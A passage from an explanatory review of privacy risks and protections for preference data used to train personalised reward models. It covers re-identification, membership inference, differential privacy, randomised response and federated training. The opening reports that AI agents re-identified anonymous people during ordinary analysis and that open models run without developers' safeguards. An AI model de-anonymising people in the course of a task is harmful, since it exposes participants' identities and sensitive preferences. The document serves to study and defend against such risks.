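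A researcher could also identify someone without trying. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of anonymous and named sources containing matching clues. Even when the task was ordinary analysis, an agent built on Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Researchers who use agents to study preference data should therefore not give them access to the web or to files that contain names. Users can't rely on the agents to refuse, because anyone can freely download some of the most successful models in AgentDoxx and run them without the developer's safeguards.

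Controlled access gives stronger protection. Approved researchers could train reward models on the full text inside a secure system and take out only the results. Wen and Li chose a similar approach for AgentDoxx, keeping the interviews and identities private and designing a service that would let others run tests under supervision.

With controlled access, the reward model can be trained on every word and label. But other researchers have to apply, wait and work with the tools provided, and the team has to run the system for years. Fewer people would find errors like the formatting fault in LoRe's code. The team would also need to check any trained model before it left the system, because models can leak their training data.

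### Releasing labels without participants' text

A reward model scores text, so preference labels are of little use without the prompts and responses. Researchers can partly replace the text by publishing measurements of it. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* needs only 12 such numbers for each comparison. With those numbers and the labels, other researchers could refit the same kind of model without seeing anyone's memories. But they couldn't test a new idea, such as whether people dislike jokes in formal letters, unless the original team had already measured the relevant features.

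The privacy problem is much smaller when the team writes the prompts itself. If it also leaves out the annotators' explanations, it can publish the prompts, responses, labels and codes without releasing any text the annotators wrote. In Community Alignment, such a release would include only the opening comparisons on the shared prompts, about 11% of the dataset. Those prompts avoid many sensitive subjects, so a reward model trained on them alone would learn less about the topics that divide people most.

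For most user-specific datasets, a sensible compromise is to publish the labels on shared prompts openly and keep participants' own text and detailed demographics under controlled access. If the team also wants to publish the text, it could first ask some participants for permission to test whether an AI system can identify them. The team could then check the system's guesses with these volunteers, which an outside researcher could not do. If the system identified none of 300 randomly chosen volunteers, its true identification rate would probably be below 1%. In a dataset of 1,500 people, up to 15 could still be identifiable, and a later system might identify more.

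## Training with a mathematical privacy guarantee

Releasing a model trained on preference data can reveal something about the data, even if the data itself stays on a secure server. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Differential privacy limits what any such test can reveal by adding random noise, but the noise makes the model less accurate.

### How much a trained model reveals

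*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the preference records used to train a language model can be identified from the model. The method compares how likely the model is to write each response in a record before and after this training. If training made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, the record was probably in the training data.

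The test's score is how often it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5. The test scored 0.93 on a Mistral 7B model trained with DPO on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and 0.52 on the same model trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning doesn't train the assistant directly on the responses in the dataset.

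The task also affects the score. When the preferred responses were simply positive film reviews, Mistral 7B with DPO scored only 0.56. The model learned that preference from a small part of the data, which required little memorisation of individual records.

The test requires the full record and access to the starting model, so it is realistic mainly for models anyone can download. Feng and colleagues tested assistants, not reward models. A reward model learns directly from the labels, so releasing one might reveal more than the 0.52 suggests.

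User-specific data adds a risk, because a tester who knows many of one person's records can combine their results. If the test scores follow a bell curve and the records are independent, a score of 0.52 for one record rises to about 0.66 when 67 records are combined, the median number of comparisons per annotator in Community Alignment.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that such tests make the danger look larger than it is. They reviewed 13 published tests and set five conditions for a real threat:

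- The training data could reveal a sensitive fact about someone with certainty.
- The model does not perform much better on its training data than on new data.
- The model is accurate enough for someone to use it in practice.
- At least 95% of the records that the test flags really are training records, even if only 10% of the candidates are.
- An attacker could afford to run the test.

None of the 13 met all five conditions, and only 16 of the 61 combinations of test and dataset met the 95% condition. If a test flags 7.3% of training records and 0.1% of other records, 98.6% of its flags are correct when half the candidates are training records, but only 89% are correct when a tenth are. If an outsider used this test to look for 1,500 participants among 100,000 people, about half the flags would be wrong.

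The critique covers models that classify images, tables and other data, so it doesn't settle how much preference-trained language models reveal. Near-certainty is also a strict standard, since an employer might act on a strong suspicion. But Jebreel and colleagues reasonably warn against giving up accuracy to stop attacks that rarely work. The main counterargument is that membership tests measure only known attacks, while differential privacy also limits attacks nobody has invented yet.

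### What differential privacy promises

Suppose *D* is a dataset that includes P-0412's choice of the formal letter, and *D′* is the same dataset with that choice reversed. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. The other number, *δ*, allows a small probability that the limit fails, often set at one in 100,000.

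If *ε* is 1 and *δ* is 0, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with one dataset as with the other. Someone who is 50% sure that P-0412 chose the formal letter can become at most 73% sure by studying the model. This limit holds whatever else that person knows, so the team doesn't have to guess what outsiders might know, as it does with k-anonymity.

Differential privacy doesn't hide general patterns. If a model shows that nearly everyone prefers a formal tone in letters to landlords, people can infer that P-0412 probably does too, even if P-0412 never took part.

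The meaning of *ε* depends on what differs between the two datasets:

| Unit of protection | What can differ | What it hides about P-0412 |
|---|---|---|
| One label | One choice, with the same prompt and responses | Whether P-0412 picked the formal letter |
| One record | A prompt, its responses and the choice | The request about the boiler as well |
| One person | Everything that one person contributed | All forty prompts and choices together |

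Some methods combine these units by protecting all of one person's labels but none of their prompts. That suits datasets whose prompts were written by the team. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so protecting only the labels would leave the most revealing text unprotected.

Privacy loss accumulates across a person's records. Under basic composition, the simplest rule, the values of *ε* add up, so 67 labels with an *ε* of 1 each give a total of 67. The limit on the ratio is then about 10²⁹, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

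A guarantee that covers all of a person's data would also help when someone withdraws. If *ε* is small, training without that person's data would have been nearly as likely to produce the existing model. The team would still have to delete the person's records.

### Randomising each label

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, protects a label before the team sees it. The annotator's device reports the true choice with probability *k* and the opposite choice otherwise:

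$$k = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

With an *ε* of 1, the device keeps the label with probability 0.731 and reverses it with probability 0.269. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but the team can still estimate the overall split. If 60% of the reports favour the formal letter, the estimated true share is

$$\frac{0.600-0.269}{0.731-0.269} \approx 0.72$$

A reward model trained on the reports in the ordinary way would learn the 60%. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, correct for this by changing the loss. If *d* is the reward of the reported winner minus that of the other response, their loss is

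$$L = -k\log\sigma(d) + (1-k)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Averaged over the random reversals, this equals 2*k* − 1 times the Bradley-Terry loss on the true label. The reversals therefore cancel out on average, but the reward model needs more data to learn equally well. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, show that *n* randomised labels are worth about (2*k* − 1)² × *n* true ones:

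| *ε* for one label | Chance of keeping the label | Value of 100,000 randomised labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 250 true labels |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 6,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 21,400 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 58,000 |

Much more information is lost if the guarantee has to cover a whole person rather than a single label. To hold the total *ε* to 1 for someone with 67 labels, the device can use an *ε* of only 1/67 for each, so it keeps each label with probability 0.504. If 3,603 people, the number in Community Alignment, gave 67 two-way labels each, their 241,000 labels would carry about as much information as 13 true ones.

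Collecting one label from each person, with an *ε* of 1, would be equivalent to about 770. Long records, which personalisation needs, are therefore a disadvantage under randomised response. Less pessimistic rules for adding up privacy loss would help only slightly, raising the chance of keeping each of the 67 labels unchanged to about 0.506 with a *δ* of one in 100,000.

Repeated judgments also weaken privacy. If the device randomises each answer independently, someone can recover the user's true choice by averaging many answers to the same question.

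### Adding noise during training

Noise does much less damage if the team collects the true labels and adds noise only to what it computes from them, but annotators then have to trust the team with their real choices.

Suppose the 3,603 people each label 67 pairs of formal and casual letters, and the team wants to know how often people chose the formal one. With randomised response and a total *ε* of 1 per person, the estimate would typically be off by about 14 percentage points. The team could instead average each person's labels and then average across people. One person can change that result by at most 1/3,603, so adding random noise of about 0.04 percentage points is enough to achieve the same *ε*.

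Training a reward model takes many small steps, and each step can reveal something. The usual private method protects a whole person as follows:

1. Pick a random group of people.
2. For each person, average the gradients from their labels. A gradient is the list of changes to the model that would reduce the loss.
3. Shorten any person's average gradient that exceeds a limit *C*, which is called clipping.
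4. Average the results, add noise in proportion to *C*, and update the model.

If *B* is the group, *g_u* is person *u*'s average gradient, *η* is the step size and *ξ* is the noise, the update to the model's parameters *θ* is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{u\in B} g_u\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_u\rVert}\Big) + \xi\right)$$

With a length limit of 1 on each person's gradient, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. Someone with ten thousand labels therefore can't move the model further in one step than someone with ten.

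*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise further with a method called AUP-RLHF. Averages over many labels tend to be similar from person to person, so the method checks that most people's gradients are close together, removes the outliers, and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread rather than to a fixed limit.

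That approach assumes that everyone shares one reward function, so it is risky for people with uncommon tastes. The method stops if fewer than about 80% of pairs of users have similar gradients, and it drops any user whose gradient is similar to those of less than half the group. If the similarity test were strict enough to separate formal from casual users, the method would stop in a 70/30 population, where only 58% of pairs match. In a 95/5 population, it would continue but drop the 5%.

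### How dataset size changes the cost

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows, the extra error from privacy shrinks faster with noise added during training than with randomised response. With 100 times as many labels, this extra error falls to a hundredth of its size with noise added during training, and to a tenth with randomised response. In their simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, error was lowest without privacy, higher with noise added during training, and highest with randomised response.

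*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) proves that with enough data, privacy doesn't reduce the rate at which its method learns to choose the best response. The method adds noise to the share of people who prefer each response. With an *ε* of 0.5 and a *δ* of one in 100,000, the noise on a pair that 20 people judged would typically be 48 percentage points, compared with a sampling error of 11. If 5,000 people judged the pair, about as many as answered each prompt in the YouGov survey, the noise would be 0.2 points and the sampling error 0.7.

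Both results protect a single label. Someone who answered 20 prompts with an *ε* of 0.5 each would have a total *ε* of 10 under basic composition.

### Results on language models

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) protect whole records, including the prompts. They add noise only while training the reward model, which is then used to choose among drafts from a public language model. Choosing drafts uses no more private data, so it adds nothing to *ε*. If a developer instead reused annotators' prompts to train the assistant, the guarantee would no longer cover the whole process.

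| Study | What it protects | Prompts | Data and model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One label | Unprotected | 38,821 Anthropic comparisons, Llama 3.2 1B | Win rate of 53.0% at *ε* = 0.1, 55.4% at 0.5 and 60.7% at 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | All of one person's labels | Assumed public | 1,800 users with 50 labels each on summaries, Gemma 2 2B | Win rate of 39% at *ε* = 3 and 63% at 8 |
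| Cho and Sun | One whole record | Protected | 32,000 Anthropic comparisons, Gemma 2B | Accuracy of 58.9% at *ε* = 0.5, 59.4% at 1 and 59.7% at 2 |

Chowdhury and colleagues also leave the prompts unprotected, as do Chen and Tan. The percentages in the table are not comparable across rows because the studies measured different things.

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the starting model had a win rate of 53.8%, so training with an *ε* of 0.1 did not improve it. This fits their formula, which makes the labels at that *ε* worth only about 97 true ones. The improvement at 0.5 is small enough to be due to chance. A model trained with DPO and no privacy scored 70.4%, but the private models were trained with a different method, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

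Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from the trained model with those from the starting model. With an *ε* of 3, all the private methods did worse than the starting model. AUP-RLHF clearly beat it only with an *ε* of 8. That guarantee is very weak, because in the worst case it lets someone go from 50% to 99.97% sure about a person's labels, though real attacks may fall far short of that.

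In a calculation with an *ε* of 3 and a fixed total number of labels, going from 5 labels per person to 50 more than tripled the noise in AUP-RLHF, because fewer people took part in each step. For a fixed budget, private training therefore works better with a few labels from each of many people, while personalisation works better with many labels from each of fewer people.

Cho and Sun got useful accuracy with a much smaller *ε*, but it covers only one record at a time. For a person with 67 records, an *ε* of 0.5 adds up to 33.5. Two methods that also add noise when training the assistant scored only 52% to 53%. Those scores are not quite comparable with the others, because Cho and Sun counted how often the assistant gave the preferred response a higher total probability. Longer responses tend to have lower total probabilities, which could affect the scores.

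There are still good reasons to add the noise at the reward model. If the reward model only learns weights on fixed embeddings, the gradient from each comparison has an upper limit. When training changes the assistant directly, a very unlikely response can produce a very large gradient, and clipping it distorts what the assistant learns. Cho and Sun don't report their reward model's accuracy without privacy, but its accuracy with privacy hardly changed as *ε* rose from 0.5 to 2, so the fixed embeddings probably limited accuracy more than the noise did.

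Their simulations gave more mixed results. With 1,000 comparisons, their method clearly beat private DPO when the assistant had to stay close to its starting point. With 100 comparisons and more freedom to change, private DPO did better because the reward model's errors had more effect on the assistant.

### Why the guarantee conflicts with personalisation

Differential privacy for a person requires the results to be nearly the same whatever that person's labels are, but a personal reward model is useful only if its results depend on them.

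The conflict is severe in the 70/30 population. If a developer publishes a personal setting for each user, formal or casual, with an *ε* of 1 and a *δ* of 0, the setting can be right for at most 73% of users, however many labels each person gives. Choosing formal for everyone is already right for 70%. At the 73% limit, users would get the style they would have chosen about 68% of the time, compared with 66% from the pooled model and 90% if the developer knew everyone's taste exactly.

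An *ε* of 3 would raise the figure to 86%, but that limit covers everything the developer publishes about the person. If the setting also described preferred length, warmth and level of detail, all these preferences would have to share the same *ε*. On human data, the best personalised models were only about two percentage points more accurate than pooled ones, so even a small loss of accuracy from noise could cancel the benefit.

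A privacy guarantee interferes less with learning a taste that many people share than with learning one person's taste. Suppose a team adds up one number from each of 500 people, clipped so that nobody contributes more than 1. Adding noise with a typical size of about 5 would be enough for an *ε* of 1 and a *δ* of one in 100,000. That noise hides any one person's contribution, but 15 people with the same uncommon taste can contribute 15 in total, which stands out. Real training is harder because it repeats this for many numbers over many steps.

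### Keeping the personal part with the user

A developer can train the shared part of a reward model with differential privacy and let each user's device learn the personal part without noise, because a user's preferences don't have to be hidden from that user. This suits models that combine shared reward functions using personal weights, because each device only has to learn a few numbers.

In the earlier example with two letters, the developer would send every device the functions for formality and brevity. P-0412's device would learn the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from choices made on the device, use them to pick between draft responses, and never send them to the developer. The guarantee for everyone else would still hold, because the device uses other people's data only through the shared functions.

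The developer also needs labels to train those functions. In federated training, the labels stay on people's devices. The server sends the current functions to many devices. Each device fits its own weights and calculates how its labels would change the functions. The server then averages the changes from all these devices and repeats the process.

Cho and Sun leave both training across devices and privately combining several reward models for future work. The language-model experiments in the table each train one reward model for everyone, so they don't show whether shared functions can capture uncommon tastes despite the noise. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* tested local storage, but not with a shared reward model.

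Federated training doesn't protect people's privacy by itself. In a reward model with fixed embeddings, a single comparison moves the weights in the direction from the rejected response's embedding to the chosen one's. Anyone who sees that change and knows the two responses can tell which one the person chose. Secure aggregation encrypts the changes so that the server receives only their total, but if the server's operator knows what everyone else sent, they can subtract it to recover the remaining person's change. The devices therefore also need to clip their changes, and either the devices or the server must add noise.

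Personal weights can also leak while the assistant is in use. Suppose a company's server drafts a formal and a casual letter, and P-0412's device picks the formal one. If P-0412 then asks for a shorter version, the device has to send the server its choice so that the right letter is shortened. After a few such requests, the company could work out P-0412's taste without seeing the weights. Running the language model on the device would prevent this but limit the user to models small enough to run there.
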